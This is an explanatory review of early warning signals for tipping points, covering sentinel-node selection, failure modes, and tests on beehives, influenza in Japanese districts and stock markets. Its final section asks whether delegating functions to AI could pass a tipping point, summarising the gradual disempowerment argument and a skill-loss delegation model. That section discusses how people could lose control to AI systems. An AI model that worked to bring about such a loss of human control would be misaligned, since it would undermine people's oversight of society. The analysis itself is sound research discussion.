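The researchers also tried two selection rules that don't need a map. The five nodes with the largest standard deviations did about as well as the best five, but nodes chosen for strong correlations with the others did worse. This supports the first DNB criterion, higher fluctuation, more than the second, higher correlation. Ranking nodes by standard deviation takes a lot of data, though. They had 250 readings per node, and the signal became much weaker when they used only the first ten readings to choose the sentinels.

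Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals for network dynamics*, tested whether covariances between nodes improve warning signals. They simulated 23 networks with four kinds of dynamics: two-state nodes, species that help each other, gene regulation and an epidemic. One signal was the average variance of five randomly chosen nodes. Replacing most or all of these variances with covariances lowered τ by 0.55 to 0.69 in three of the four models and by 0.09 in the gene model. Using both the variances and covariances of the five nodes was also worse than using the variances alone.

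The main reason is estimation error. If two nodes have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the typical relative error of their estimated covariance is √((1 + 1/ρ²)/(L − 1)), where L is the number of samples. For a variance it is √(2/(L − 1)). With 100 samples, the typical error is 14% for a variance and 35% for a covariance between nodes with a correlation of 0.3.

The two errors become equal as ρ approaches 1, so the result has little bearing on a true leading group just before a transition. It matters more early on, when a warning would be most useful but the group's members are still weakly correlated. Yu and colleagues chose most of their pairs at random and acknowledge that a carefully selected set of covariances might perform better than the variances. They did not test the composite index.

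### Why random choice works in some studies

*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) uses spatial signals, which compare many nodes at one moment, instead of temporal signals, which follow each node over time. Nodes with many neighbours differ from nodes with few even when the system is far from any threshold, and these lasting differences can hide the warning. For example, when the researchers weakened the coupling, the nodes became more alike and the variance across them fell as the threshold approached.

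Bandara and colleagues therefore subtracted each node's own average, measured far from the threshold, and calculated the variance of what was left. They tried this on 40 networks in ten scenarios. In eight scenarios, the signal rose significantly more steeply before the transition in at least 85% of the networks, and in the other two it did so in at least 60%. Even 200 readings from a single node gave a weaker warning than one reading from every node.

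In one study, about 20% of the nodes gave nearly as good a warning as all of them. Of the eight ways of choosing this subset that were compared, none did much better than a random choice. However, MacLaren and colleagues had earlier found that signals from random nodes showed no upward trend or even fell. Two other studies from 2026 also found that the choice of nodes matters.

| Study | Readings | Nodes watched | Result of random choice |
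|---|---|---|---|
| MacLaren and colleagues | 250 per node over time | 5 | No upward trend |
| Bandara and colleagues | One per node, minus its baseline | 5% to 100% | As good as any rule |
| Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* | Many per node over time | 3 to 5 | Worse than choosing by behaviour near the transition |
| Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026), in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* | One per node | About 4 in a network of 60 to 140 | Occasional severe failure |

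Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers used the random nodes. MacLaren and colleagues drew five new random nodes at every step, so the signal switched between nodes that normally fluctuate by different amounts, some of which had already jumped. Bandara and colleagues chose their nodes early, kept the same ones and stopped at the first jump.

Subtracting the baseline also makes the nodes nearly interchangeable, because their readings then behave roughly like random draws from one distribution. Any sufficiently large sample of nodes can therefore be used to estimate the variance. With 20 independent nodes instead of 100, the typical error in that estimate rises from 14% to 32%, which hardly matters if the variance grows several-fold. With four nodes, the error would be 82%, and the choice of nodes would matter much more.

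Random choice also works better in Bandara and colleagues' models because each network is connected and every influence is positive, which gives every node some share in the slow mode. If most variables in a system had no share in it, a random fifth of all the variables could miss the leading group or include too few of its members to show a signal.

Kato and Masuda simulated oscillators that gradually synchronise. On two of three signals, three to five nodes chosen for their behaviour at 90% of the critical coupling strength gave nearly as good a warning as all the nodes. But choosing them requires observing every node once, ideally close to a threshold whose position is unknown.

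Masuda and colleagues had another goal, to reconstruct the state of every node from a few readings. This requires sentinels that differ from each other, and a few chosen at random may all carry the same information.

### Abrupt changes without slowing down

Choosing better nodes can't help if the system doesn't slow down before it changes. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* sorts abrupt changes into five types, and the classical warning signs apply to just one, in which slowly changing conditions push the system past a threshold. The other four can happen while the old state is still stable:

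- **Shock:** a single large event moves the system into another state. A storm that uproots every plant in a clear lake could leave it murky, even if the lake had been recovering quickly from ordinary storms.
- **Noise-induced tipping:** random disturbances happen to add up and carry the system over the hill.
- **Rate-induced tipping:** conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. A forest can shift its range as the climate warms, but it may die out if its climate zone moves faster than its seeds spread.
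- **Phase-space tipping:** the same disturbance is harmless at one moment and fatal at another. A rodent population that rises and falls in cycles might survive a harsh winter at its peak and die out in an identical winter at its low point.

In the equation dx/dt = x − x³ plus random noise, noise alone can make the system jump between its stable states at −1 and 1. The system always recovers from small disturbances around these states at a rate of 2. At a noise strength of 0.25, a standard approximation gives an average wait of about 13,000 time units before a jump. At a strength of 0.4, the wait is about 100. A long record would show stronger noise in the second case, but no change over time that could be used to predict the jump.

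For rate-induced tipping, let dx/dt = (x + c)² − 1, where c is an outside condition. For any fixed c, the system has a stable state and again recovers at a rate of 2. If c rises by 0.9 per time unit, x lags behind its moving stable state but keeps following it. If c rises by 1.1, x can't keep up and escapes. If someone stopped the change at any moment and measured recovery near the stable state, the rate would still be 2. The lag might give some warning, and Nathaniel and colleagues designed their method to cover this kind of tipping too.

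### Slowing down without an abrupt change

False alarms can occur even when recovery does slow down. Suppose a population grows according to dx/dt = (b − m)x − x², where b is the birth rate and m the death rate. Its equilibrium size and its recovery rate are both b − m. As m rises toward b, the population recovers more slowly and its variance rises, but it shrinks steadily to zero without a sudden drop. Counting the population gives a simpler warning here than measuring its fluctuations.

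The signals can also appear when recovery hasn't changed. The common shocks described earlier can produce the complete DNB pattern. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that gradually strengthening noise gives a Kendall's τ close to that of a real approach to a threshold. Checking autocorrelation should reveal this error, but only if each disturbance is unrelated to the one before.

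Stormy days often come in a row, for example. In the lake model from the first section, half of each deviation remains after a day. If the disturbances are unrelated from day to day, the lake's autocorrelation is 0.5 and its variance is 1.33. If the disturbances stay the same size but have an autocorrelation of 0.8, the lake's autocorrelation rises to 0.93 and its variance to 3.11. Both classical signs appear, although the lake still recovers as quickly as before.

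*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats this kind of false slowing as the sharpest available test for any theory of early warning. Checking for it requires some record of the disturbances, such as the weather over the lake, and many studies have no such record.

### Signals too weak for the data

A third failure occurs when the system does slow down but the measurements don't show it in time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider a measurement that mixes the slowing variable with unrelated fluctuations. Let d be the distance to the threshold. The variance of the measurement is then

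V = s²/(4√d) + u²/(2b)

where s and u are the strengths of the disturbances in the slowing and the unrelated part, and b is the recovery rate of the unrelated part. Only the first term grows as d shrinks.

Suppose an analyst raises the alarm once the variance is 50% above its starting value. If the measurement contains only the slowing part, the alarm comes with 44% of the original distance to the threshold left. If s and u are equal, b is 1 and d starts at 0.5, 21% is left. If u is ten times s, only 0.02% is left, and random noise would probably cause the jump before the alarm. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a warning doesn't rule out an approaching transition. They also show that an analyst who ignores the unrelated part will overestimate the distance to the threshold.

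Choosing a group could help prevent this failure more than any other, because variables with a large share in the slow mode relative to their other fluctuations show the rise earlier.

Data processing can also remove the signal. Many analysts subtract the previous day's value from each reading to eliminate trends. In the lake model, when the fraction of a deviation that remains each day rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the variance of the readings rises nearly tenfold, but the variance of the day-to-day differences falls slightly, from 1.05 to 1.01.

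### Ten beehives and three tests

Honeybee colonies sometimes collapse within months, and beekeepers can measure the temperature inside a hive cheaply and continuously. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, checked whether such data could warn of a collapse. They divided the question into three tests:

- **Dynamical plausibility:** can the system undergo a kind of transition that slowing down should precede?
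- **Detectability:** could the available measurements show the slowing?
- **Predictive utility:** does the signal separate systems that will collapse from those that won't, early enough to be useful?

Colonies pass the first test, at least in models. In all three models the researchers analysed, the death rate of foragers, the bees that collect food, slowly rises, and the colony recovers more slowly as this rate nears a threshold. But the colony shrinks gradually to zero, like the population above, instead of dropping suddenly from a healthy size, so a beekeeper would notice the decline without any statistics. Solving the simplest model with the paper's values gives about 7,400 bees at a death rate of 0.25 per day and about 260 at 0.35, just below the threshold of roughly 0.355.

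For the second test, the team simulated this model at ten death rates and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. With a year of data, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. The signals became significant after about 1,600 days. The researchers describe this as about four years, but each death rate had its own record of that length, so the test used about 44 years of simulated data in total.

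The model's equations suggest why a year is too short. Half of a disturbance fades in about 52 days at a death rate of 0.25, but takes about 900 days at 0.35, so a one-year record contains only part of such a slow swing. The true variance grows about 17-fold between these two death rates, while the variance within a single year would only roughly double. The paper gives much faster recovery rates of 0.078 and 0.056 per day, but these are probably wrong, since the recovery rate has to approach zero at the threshold.

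For the third test, the team used data from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Beekeepers had treated five hives against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and left the other five untreated. All the treated colonies survived, but four of the untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. For each date, the researchers calculated the indicators using only the data recorded up to then, as a beekeeper would have to.

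Each indicator's score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if the indicator perfectly separates collapsing from surviving colonies and about 0.5 if it does no better than guessing.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Average temperature did best, but none of these values clearly differs from guessing. With ten hives, the AUC of a useless indicator typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.2 by chance. The study is also too small to rule out that one of the indicators is moderately useful.

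The researchers chose the best threshold for average temperature using the same ten hives, which should make the alarm look more accurate than it is. Even so, with the daily data, the alarm went off in all five treated hives, which survived, and in only three of the five untreated ones. With the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten, since every hive cools toward winter whether or not the colony is dying.

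Proverbio and colleagues give several reasons for the poor performance. Temperature is a poor substitute for colony size, since some hives stayed warm while they lost bees and others cooled while their numbers held steady. The death rate may also change too quickly for the theory to apply. And the temperature fluctuations were already strongly autocorrelated at the start, leaving little room for a further rise.

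To remove the daily cycle from the 20-minute data, the researchers subtracted each reading from the one a day later, which probably weakened any rise in variance. But variance did even worse in the daily averages, where they did not do this. The two groups of hives also stood 4 km apart, so a difference between the sites could have affected the comparison.

The study tested only single-variable indicators. The researchers expect that combining several would strengthen weak signals without solving the underlying problem. A DNB analysis of the hives would have needed more kinds of measurement, such as weight, sound and flight activity.

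### Studying only the systems that collapsed

The hive study could count false alarms because half of its colonies had received treatment and survived. Many studies of early warnings begin with a known collapse and look for signals before it. These studies measure how many collapses had a warning signal, but a beekeeper or doctor who sees a signal needs to know how likely a collapse is. Proverbio and colleagues call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom error of treating evidence as proof of guilt because it would be unlikely if the accused were innocent.

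Suppose 10 of 100 lakes are about to turn murky, and variance rises beforehand in 8 of them. A study of those ten lakes would report a success rate of 80%. If variance also rises in 63 of the other 90 lakes, perhaps because the weather is getting stormier, only 8 of the 71 lakes with rising variance will turn murky.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also produce a warning signal that similar systems don't generally show. A system that jumps by chance usually does so after several disturbances in the same direction. Its last measurements before the jump therefore tend to show larger and longer deviations than usual, even though it recovers from disturbances as quickly as before. Researchers who collect only such cases will often find rising variance and autocorrelation. A comparison with similar systems that survived, measured over the same period, would reveal the error.

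The sentinel comparisons have the same limitation. Their simulations were set up to approach a transition, so they show which nodes give the clearest rise beforehand, but not which would raise the fewest false alarms in a network that stays stable.

### Better indicators proposed in 2026

Masuda's method, TIPMOC, is meant to distinguish an approaching transition from an ordinary trend. Near a threshold, the variance should rise faster and faster along a mathematically predictable curve. The method fits both this curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far, and gives a warning when the curve fits much better three times in a row.

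TIPMOC detected all 100 simulated approaches to a threshold, and its false-alarm rate was low in tests without one. It was less accurate at predicting where the threshold was. In one run, the noise-free threshold was at 3.08, the alarm came at 2.70, and the estimate was 3.19. Estimates made at the earliest alarms tended to be far too low.

The method also needs 100 samples at each of up to 50 levels of the control parameter, far more data than most disease studies have. Anything else that makes the variance accelerate, such as noise that grows faster and faster, could probably still trigger a false warning.

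*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* recommends looking at several properties together. As its climate model approached the cold state, recovery slowed and unusually cold years clustered together more. Warm extremes did not change in the same way, and this difference shows the direction of the danger. Temperatures at different latitudes also became less synchronized. A shock or a change in the weather would be less likely to produce all of these signs at once, but the paper tests them on one model whose threshold is already known.

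The model's threshold also depends on details that researchers can't measure exactly. In the paper, changing how strongly the planet reflects sunlight within a narrow range of conditions added another pair of thresholds. A good estimate of the distance to one threshold could therefore miss a closer one.

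## Has the method worked on epidemics and financial markets?

The method has worked only partly on epidemics and financial markets. Warning signals came before most influenza seasons in two regions of Japan and before some large price movements on stock markets. But influenza returns every winter and large price swings tend to come in clusters, so simpler rules might have done about as well. Most of these studies also don't count false alarms.

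According to a 2025 review by Proverbio and colleagues, researchers designed the method for sets of biological samples and only later suggested using it on time series, including epidemic data. Following one city or one market over time is closer to the theory than comparing different mice in a disease study, and it avoids mixing healthy and ill individuals. However, trends and outside events can then produce false warnings.

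### Influenza in city districts

In *Detecting early-warning signals of influenza outbreak based on dynamic network marker* (2018), Chen, Chen and colleagues treated city districts as the interacting variables. They used weekly numbers of influenza patients per clinic from 2009 to 2016 for the 23 wards of Tokyo and 30 districts of Hokkaido, Japan's northern island. Each ward and its direct neighbours formed one candidate group, and the researchers calculated standard deviations and correlations over the latest five weeks.

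The signal came before every seasonal outbreak in Tokyo, on average four weeks ahead, and before six of seven in Hokkaido. The paper gives no count of false alarms.

The lead time is measured to the peak in patient numbers, but the threshold in the theory is the point where the epidemic starts growing, when each infected person begins to infect more than one other on average. The peak comes later, when that number falls back to one. A signal four weeks before the peak can therefore come well after the epidemic has started. If cases at most double each week, patient numbers four weeks before the peak are already at least a sixteenth of their maximum.

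Ordinary growth can also produce much of the signal. Suppose cases rise by 30% a week in every ward. In any five-week window, each ward's standard deviation is then 41% of its average, so it grows as fast as the number of cases. The correlation between any two wards is 1, even if nobody ever travels between them. The score for each ward makes this worse:

score = |change in standard deviation| × (|change in inside correlation| + |change in outside correlation|)

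The formula ignores the direction of each change, so the score also goes up when fluctuations shrink or outside correlations rise, although the criteria require the opposite changes.

According to the paper, the Tokyo peaks from 2010 to 2015 regularly fell around early January, so an alarm on 1 December every year would have given about a month's notice. The signal also came before the 2009 outbreak, which was a harder test because a new H1N1 virus caused it around October. This is encouraging, but one such case is not much evidence.

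The date of the 2014 outbreak is also unclear. The first signal came from Chuo ward in week 34, and the researchers place that year's outbreak in week 43, in late October. If the peak came in early January, as they say it generally did in these seasons, the signal was more than four months early and probably unrelated to the outbreak.

The paper compares the method with logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of an event. On the Tokyo data, the AUC was 0.898 for the network method and 0.839 for logistic regression. AUC takes false alarms into account, but the paper doesn't explain which weeks counted as the right time to warn. Comparing the method with warnings based on the calendar or a simple threshold on patient numbers would have been more informative.

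### Traders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange

Ito and colleagues had unusually detailed data on orders and trades from 5 November 2019 to the end of 2020. Each order came with an anonymous code for the virtual server that sent it, but not the trader's name. The researchers grouped servers that shared orders or behaved alike into 186 participants. Of these, 68 were high-frequency traders, 25 were brokers, 3 were general investors and 90 fitted none of these types.

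The data for each participant were minute-by-minute measures of trading, such as order volume, overlap with other participants' trades and how unevenly trades were spaced. Each trading session gave 150 values. With that many independent values, the typical error in a standard deviation is about 6%, compared with about a third for the five samples common in disease studies.

In a preliminary analysis, strong noise made the correlations and the composite index less reliable, so Ito and colleagues used only the standard deviation. Their study therefore tests only the first DNB criterion, higher fluctuation, which any burst of nervous trading would also meet.

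The researchers picked the five days with the largest one-day rises in the volatility of the Tokyo share index: 8 January, 25 February, 9 March, 13 March and 28 August 2020. They set aside one day at a time. From the other four, they chose up to ten participants whose fluctuations had grown most, and checked whether the same participants' fluctuations also grew before the day they had set aside.

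| Day set aside | Fluctuations of the chosen group beforehand |
|---|---|
| 8 January | Clear rise, possibly linked to a scheduled market date |
| 25 February | Sharp rise from a low level to a modest peak |
| 9 March | Wide swings, no clear rise |
| 13 March | Wide swings, no clear rise |
| 28 August | Clear rise |

Ito and colleagues point out that 8 January was two days before a Special Quotation Day, when the exchange sets the final settlement prices of futures and options. Traders may simply have been preparing for the settlement.

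Sudden news also moved prices on the two days with the clearest warnings. On 8 January, Iran fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq shortly before the Tokyo market opened, and on 28 August, news broke that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe would resign. Traders' behaviour could not have predicted either event. At most, it could have shown that the market was likely to overreact to news. Testing that would require similar news on days when the group had been calm.

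The test is stricter than in most disease studies, but it has three weaknesses:

- The researchers averaged each participant's fluctuations over the turbulent day and the four trading days before it. Participants could therefore join the group because they reacted on the day itself.
- For 8 January, all four days used to choose the group came later. Only the test on 28 August used the past alone, as a real forecast would.
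- The five-day periods for 9 and 13 March share a day, so the data set aside were not fully separate.

Many of the same participants appeared in the group whichever day was set aside. Ito and colleagues take this as a sign that the group is robust, but a large overlap is expected because each group was chosen using four days and any two groups have three of those days in common.

The size of a participant's business didn't explain membership in the group, since the participants who appeared in it most often did not place or execute orders unusually often. One of them, a broker, was consistently at the centre of the network of participants who traded the same shares at the same time. Ito and colleagues suggest that the group may consist of participants in structurally important positions, but one broker is weak evidence for that.

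They also acknowledge that a market is open to constant outside shocks, while the theory assumes a closed system with limited noise. They haven't yet set an alarm threshold or established how long after a rise to expect trouble. Next, they propose to analyse periods of several minutes within one trading day, which would exclude overnight news from abroad.

### A leading group of stocks

Most researchers have only share prices to work with. In *A behavioral approach to instability pathways in financial markets* (2020), Spelta, Flori and colleagues used daily prices from 2006 to 2017 to search for a leading group of stocks in the STOXX Asia/Pacific 600 index. They call this group the leading temporal module.

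They first kept only stocks whose returns showed long-term memory, meaning that price changes were related over long periods. They then clustered these stocks by correlation over a moving 200-day window. For each cluster, they calculated the composite index with autocovariance in place of standard deviation, and they took the cluster with the highest value as the module.

Autocovariance is the product of variance and autocorrelation, the two classical signs of slowing down. In the lake model, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.99 increases autocovariance 75-fold, about twice the factor for variance. But Spelta and colleagues acknowledge that a strong outside shock can still produce the same signs as a nearby threshold.

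The index rose around several crises, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the fall in Chinese shares in 2015–16. It also rose during recoveries, so a high value doesn't mean a crash is coming.

On average, a stock stayed in the module for about six weeks. Two 200-day windows six weeks apart share more than 80% of their data, so the membership changed much faster than the data behind it. An investor or regulator trying to identify the companies leading the market would get a different answer every few weeks.

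Spelta and colleagues tested the index with a trading rule. When the index was unusually high compared with the previous 15 trading days, the rule bought the market if the module's stocks had just risen on average, and bet against it if they had fallen. From 2006 to 2017, the rule returned 123% in total, compared with 13% for holding the stock market index. In 2008, the rule gained 4% while the stock market index lost 42%.

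Only 53% of the buy signals and 51% of the sell signals behind these profits were correct, although accuracy improved somewhat for larger market moves. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and featured the one that earned the most. All 12 beat holding the index over the whole period, with totals from 56% to 123%, so the choice of settings doesn't explain the whole gain. But recent returns determined the direction of each bet, so some of the profit may have come from following the trend. Half of the 123% came from 2015 and 2016.

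Spelta, Flori and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Crises*, tested the warning more directly. They used stocks from North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific between 2005 and 2018 to try to predict falls of at least 3% or 4% in each market's index. They calculated each day's signal only from data available by then.

For falls of at least 4%, both the new index and the original composite index had an AUC of about 0.8 up to a week ahead. The original index lost accuracy faster at longer lead times. The new index's AUC stayed near 0.7 up to a month ahead in North America and near 0.6 in the other two markets.

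Large falls often follow each other within days, so a signal that rises after the first one will appear to predict the next. A fairer test would count only the first large fall after a long quiet period. The researchers compared their index with the VIX, a measure of the volatility that investors expect over the next 30 days. Their index did better on average, except for 4% falls in Europe. But they averaged the VIX over the same moving window as their index, which makes the VIX slower to react to recent news.

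They also estimated how useful the signal would be to a policymaker weighing missed crises against false alarms. A usefulness of 0% means the signal is no better than always or never raising the alarm, and 100% means it forecasts perfectly. For a policymaker who gives the two errors equal weight, which the researchers consider realistic, the signal's usefulness for 3% falls was above 10% only in North America.

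### Correlation under stress

The idea that correlation and variance rise together before a crisis predates DNBs. In 1987, Alexander Gorban and colleagues compared the blood fats of newborn babies in temperate Siberia and in a city in the Far North. They concluded that when a group of similar organisms is under stress, different measurements vary more and become more strongly correlated with each other, usually before obvious symptoms appear.

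In *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation*, Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues (2021) review three decades of such work on people, mice, plants and markets. They draw a correlation graph, in which each point is a measurement and a line connects two points if their correlation is above a cut-off, such as 0.5. The graph's weight is the sum of the absolute values of the connected correlations.

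One study measured the activity of six enzymes in people who had moved to the Far North. The correlation weight was 5.81 among 54 people who had fallen ill while adapting and 1.36 among 98 who had stayed well. But the blood samples came six months after the move, so the high correlations may have resulted from the illness rather than preceded it.

Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009), in *Correlations, Risk and Crisis*, explain the effect without any threshold or interaction between individuals. Each person has limited resources for coping with a load, such as a cold climate, and the load has no visible effect until it exceeds them. The part they can't cover then affects many measurements at once, and it differs from person to person.

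Suppose two unrelated measurements each have a variance of 1. If the uncovered load raises both equally and has a standard deviation of 2 across people, each variance becomes 1 + 4 = 5 and the correlation becomes 4/5 = 0.8. Both measurements now vary more and move together, although no one is near a tipping point. A common shock causes the same problem, but the load can be gradual and lasting.

The evidence also includes exceptions. In muscle samples from children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a group of 100 genes had 85 strong correlations, against 133 in the controls. Among heart attack patients, correlations stayed low in those who died and grew in those who survived. Gorban and colleagues propose that correlations fall again when an organism is close to death, while variance keeps rising. They may be right, but then both rising and falling correlations can count as support unless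 researchers decide beforehand how close each patient is to death.

#### Companies and public fears

The 2009 paper applied the approach to 30 of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange from January 2006 to November 2008. The researchers calculated correlations between daily returns over the previous 20 trading days. Correlations rose when the market fell and dropped when it recovered. According to the 2021 review, strong correlations appeared first in the financial sector and then spread to other sectors.

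This result comes close to showing which sector moves first, but the sample was weighted towards finance. Nine of the 30 companies were financial, which gives 36 pairs within the sector, while most other sectors had one to three companies and so at most three pairs. A cluster is therefore much easier to see in finance. Correlations between days seemed to rise about two weeks before the market fell, but the researchers call this finding preliminary and note that the rise did not come before every fall.

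The 2021 review also describes a study of public fears in Ukraine. Pollsters asked people to name the three greatest threats to the country, and the study compared how common 19 fears were in six regions. Between 2009 and 2012, the weight of the correlation graph rose from 15.7 to 25.8 and the variance rose by 29%. Mass protests and a change of government followed in the winter of 2013–14.

With only six regions, chance produces many strong correlations. Nineteen unrelated fears would give an average weight of about 17 at the cut-off of 0.7, so the 2009 figure is no higher than expected by chance. The 2012 figure is clearly higher. But each person could name only three threats, so any fear that became more common made others less common, which creates correlations by itself. The study also did not compare its results with countries where fears became more correlated and no crisis followed.

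#### Who had the idea first?

Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues (2022), in *It is Useful to Analyze Correlation Graphs*, call dynamical network biomarkers a further development of their own approach, citing their papers from 1987 onward. The claim is fair for the first two criteria, higher fluctuation and higher correlation. They credit the newer work with important tools for selecting a leading group by comparing correlations inside and outside it. The 2012 method differs from their approach in making this selection and deriving it from a slow mode.

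They also dispute the threshold explanation, which they regard as a useful metaphor because nobody has observed the hidden system whose threshold is supposed to produce the signal. Their own account has a similar weakness, since they admit that nobody can directly measure the resource that organisms supposedly use up as they adapt.

### Flickering between stock exchanges

In *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, Gatfaoui and de Peretti (2019) found no rise in variance or autocorrelation, the usual signs of slowing down, before the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest the reason may be noise-induced tipping, because markets are so noisy.

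They looked instead for flickering, which here means that links between stock exchanges repeatedly appear and disappear. They used daily returns from ten European exchanges between 1998 and 2018 and removed the influence of the US market as a possible common cause. They linked two exchanges if returns on one helped predict returns on the other a day later. The warning signal rose when the network kept switching between having triangles of linked exchanges and having none.

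On data up to May 2014, the best AUC was 0.89, about a year before a change in the market. But the researchers calculated the AUC for many lead times, and the period contained only three changes between crisis and calm, which is a small sample even with thousands of daily readings.

The later data, from May 2014 to January 2018, are a better test. The signal missed the first two of four changes in trend in both Britain and France, and the first three of five in Germany. It caught only the last two in each country, when a fall ended in February 2016 and a rise began that June.

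The exchanges also became less synchronised before the 2008 crisis, with a weakly connected core of Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Connections inside this core weakened, while in the theory they should get stronger, so the pattern only slightly resembles a leading group separating from the rest.

### Longer records but few transitions

The table compares these studies with the influenza experiment on volunteers, the strongest of the disease studies.

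| Study | Record | Data behind each estimate | Events to predict | Test on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza in volunteers | 16 blood samples per person over about five days | 1 sample plus a reference set | 9 illnesses | No |
| Influenza in districts | Weekly, about 7 years | 5 weeks | 7 seasons in Hokkaido | No |
| Ito and colleagues | Every minute, 14 months | 150 minutes | 5 turbulent days | Yes, one day at a time |
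| Spelta and colleagues (2020) | Daily, 12 years | 200 days | Daily market direction | Trading rule that used only past prices |
| Gatfaoui and de Peretti | Daily, 20 years | 6 months | 3 changes of regime, then 4 or 5 changes of trend per country | Yes, a later period |

The market studies have far more data and better tests than the disease studies. For example, Ito and colleagues checked their group on a day not used to choose it, which none of the main disease studies did. But a longer record helps only if it contains more transitions. The chosen group's fluctuations rose before three of the five turbulent days in Tokyo, counting the modest rise in February. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95% for the detection rate. For detection in six of seven seasons in Hokkaido, the interval is 42% to almost 100%.

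Outside influences are also much harder to control in epidemics and markets. Koizumi and colleagues could keep their mice on the same diet and in the same conditions, and the researchers who infected the volunteers knew exactly when the virus arrived. Nobody can shield a city from the weather or a new virus strain, or a market from the news. Gatfaoui and de Peretti removed one such influence, that of the US market, but only because they knew in advance which one to measure.

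## Would a shift to AI-controlled functions have a tipping point to detect?

The shift might have a tipping point, but nobody has observed one. A DNB search can give a warning only if the present state is stable and loses its stability gradually. Here, that would mean people tend to take work back when they have handed over too much, and this tendency weakens before it fails. Some mathematical models of delegation to AI have a tipping point, but recovery slows down beforehand in only some of them. AI capabilities have also improved in large steps, which suits the method poorly.

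An AI-controlled function is a task or decision that people no longer handle, no longer check and could not readily take back. A program that trades shares within milliseconds meets the first two conditions, since nobody approves each trade, but its owner can still switch it off. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone isn't disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide, have a replacement for the AI system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. How easily people can take a function back matters most for early warning, because it corresponds to the lake's recovery after a storm.

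### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system tried to seize power. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on human work. Firms need workers, who are also their customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did this work better or more cheaply, that dependence would fade, and people would lose much of their leverage.

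Several feedbacks could speed this up:

- Once people expect AI to take over a task, they and their employers invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.
- Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying for fewer restrictions, and then profit more.
- A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil-rich states.
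- AI-generated writing and images end up in the training data of later AI systems, which then shape culture further.

Remedies can also backfire. For example, if the state paid everyone an income from AI profits, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that this process has a tipping point. They call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but a loss can be irreversible without a tipping point, as when miners empty a mine one truckload at a time. They list the location of any tipping points as a topic for research.

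Feedback doesn't guarantee a tipping point either. Suppose that for each point of influence people lose in one area, they lose a further g points elsewhere. If g is 0.5, an initial loss of 1 point levels off at 2 points in total. If g is 0.9, it levels off at 10, and if g is 1, it keeps growing. g works like the dominant eigenvalue. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that g is above zero and rising, but nobody has measured it.

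Proposed measures of human influence on the economy include workers' share of national income (about 60% in the United States for over a century), the share that goes to AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. For culture, the measure would be how much widely consumed content comes from AI. For the state, the measures would be the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and whether voting still changes outcomes.

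Most of these are levels, like average gene activity in the disease studies, and levels can be misleading. In an illustration that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic simulations, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

The argument also leaves open whether any sector would move first. Kulveit and colleagues allow that the economy, culture and the state could change at different speeds, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes human agency decaying in all three at once. In that case every sector would belong to the leading group, and a search could at best show that something was about to change.

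### A model of skill loss with a threshold near 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people lose skills when they delegate work to AI. The two variables are human skill, H, and the share of tasks people delegate, D. AI capability, K, is the control parameter. All three range from 0 to 1.

- Skill grows through practice, which people get only on the tasks they still do themselves. It grows slowly when they have little skill to build on, and again when they are close to mastery. It fades in proportion to their skill and to the share of tasks they delegate.
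- Delegation grows when AI capability exceeds human skill and shrinks when people are better. Social pressure adds to it, so delegation grows faster when many others delegate.

This creates a loop in which people who delegate more practise less, lose skill, and then have more reason to delegate. The model has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and full delegation.

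Near the skilled state, a small rise in delegation fades at a rate of γ(1 − K), where γ measures how strongly people respond to the gap between AI capability and their own skill. The rate falls from 0.5γ at K = 0.5 to 0.1γ at K = 0.9 and reaches zero at K = 1, so in the plain equations recovery slows before the threshold at K = 1. Near the threshold, delegation and skill would fluctuate widely in opposite directions, which is the pattern a DNB search looks for.

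The threshold near 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people with random disturbances. Average final skill was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues placed the threshold where the drop was steepest. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the model's other settings.

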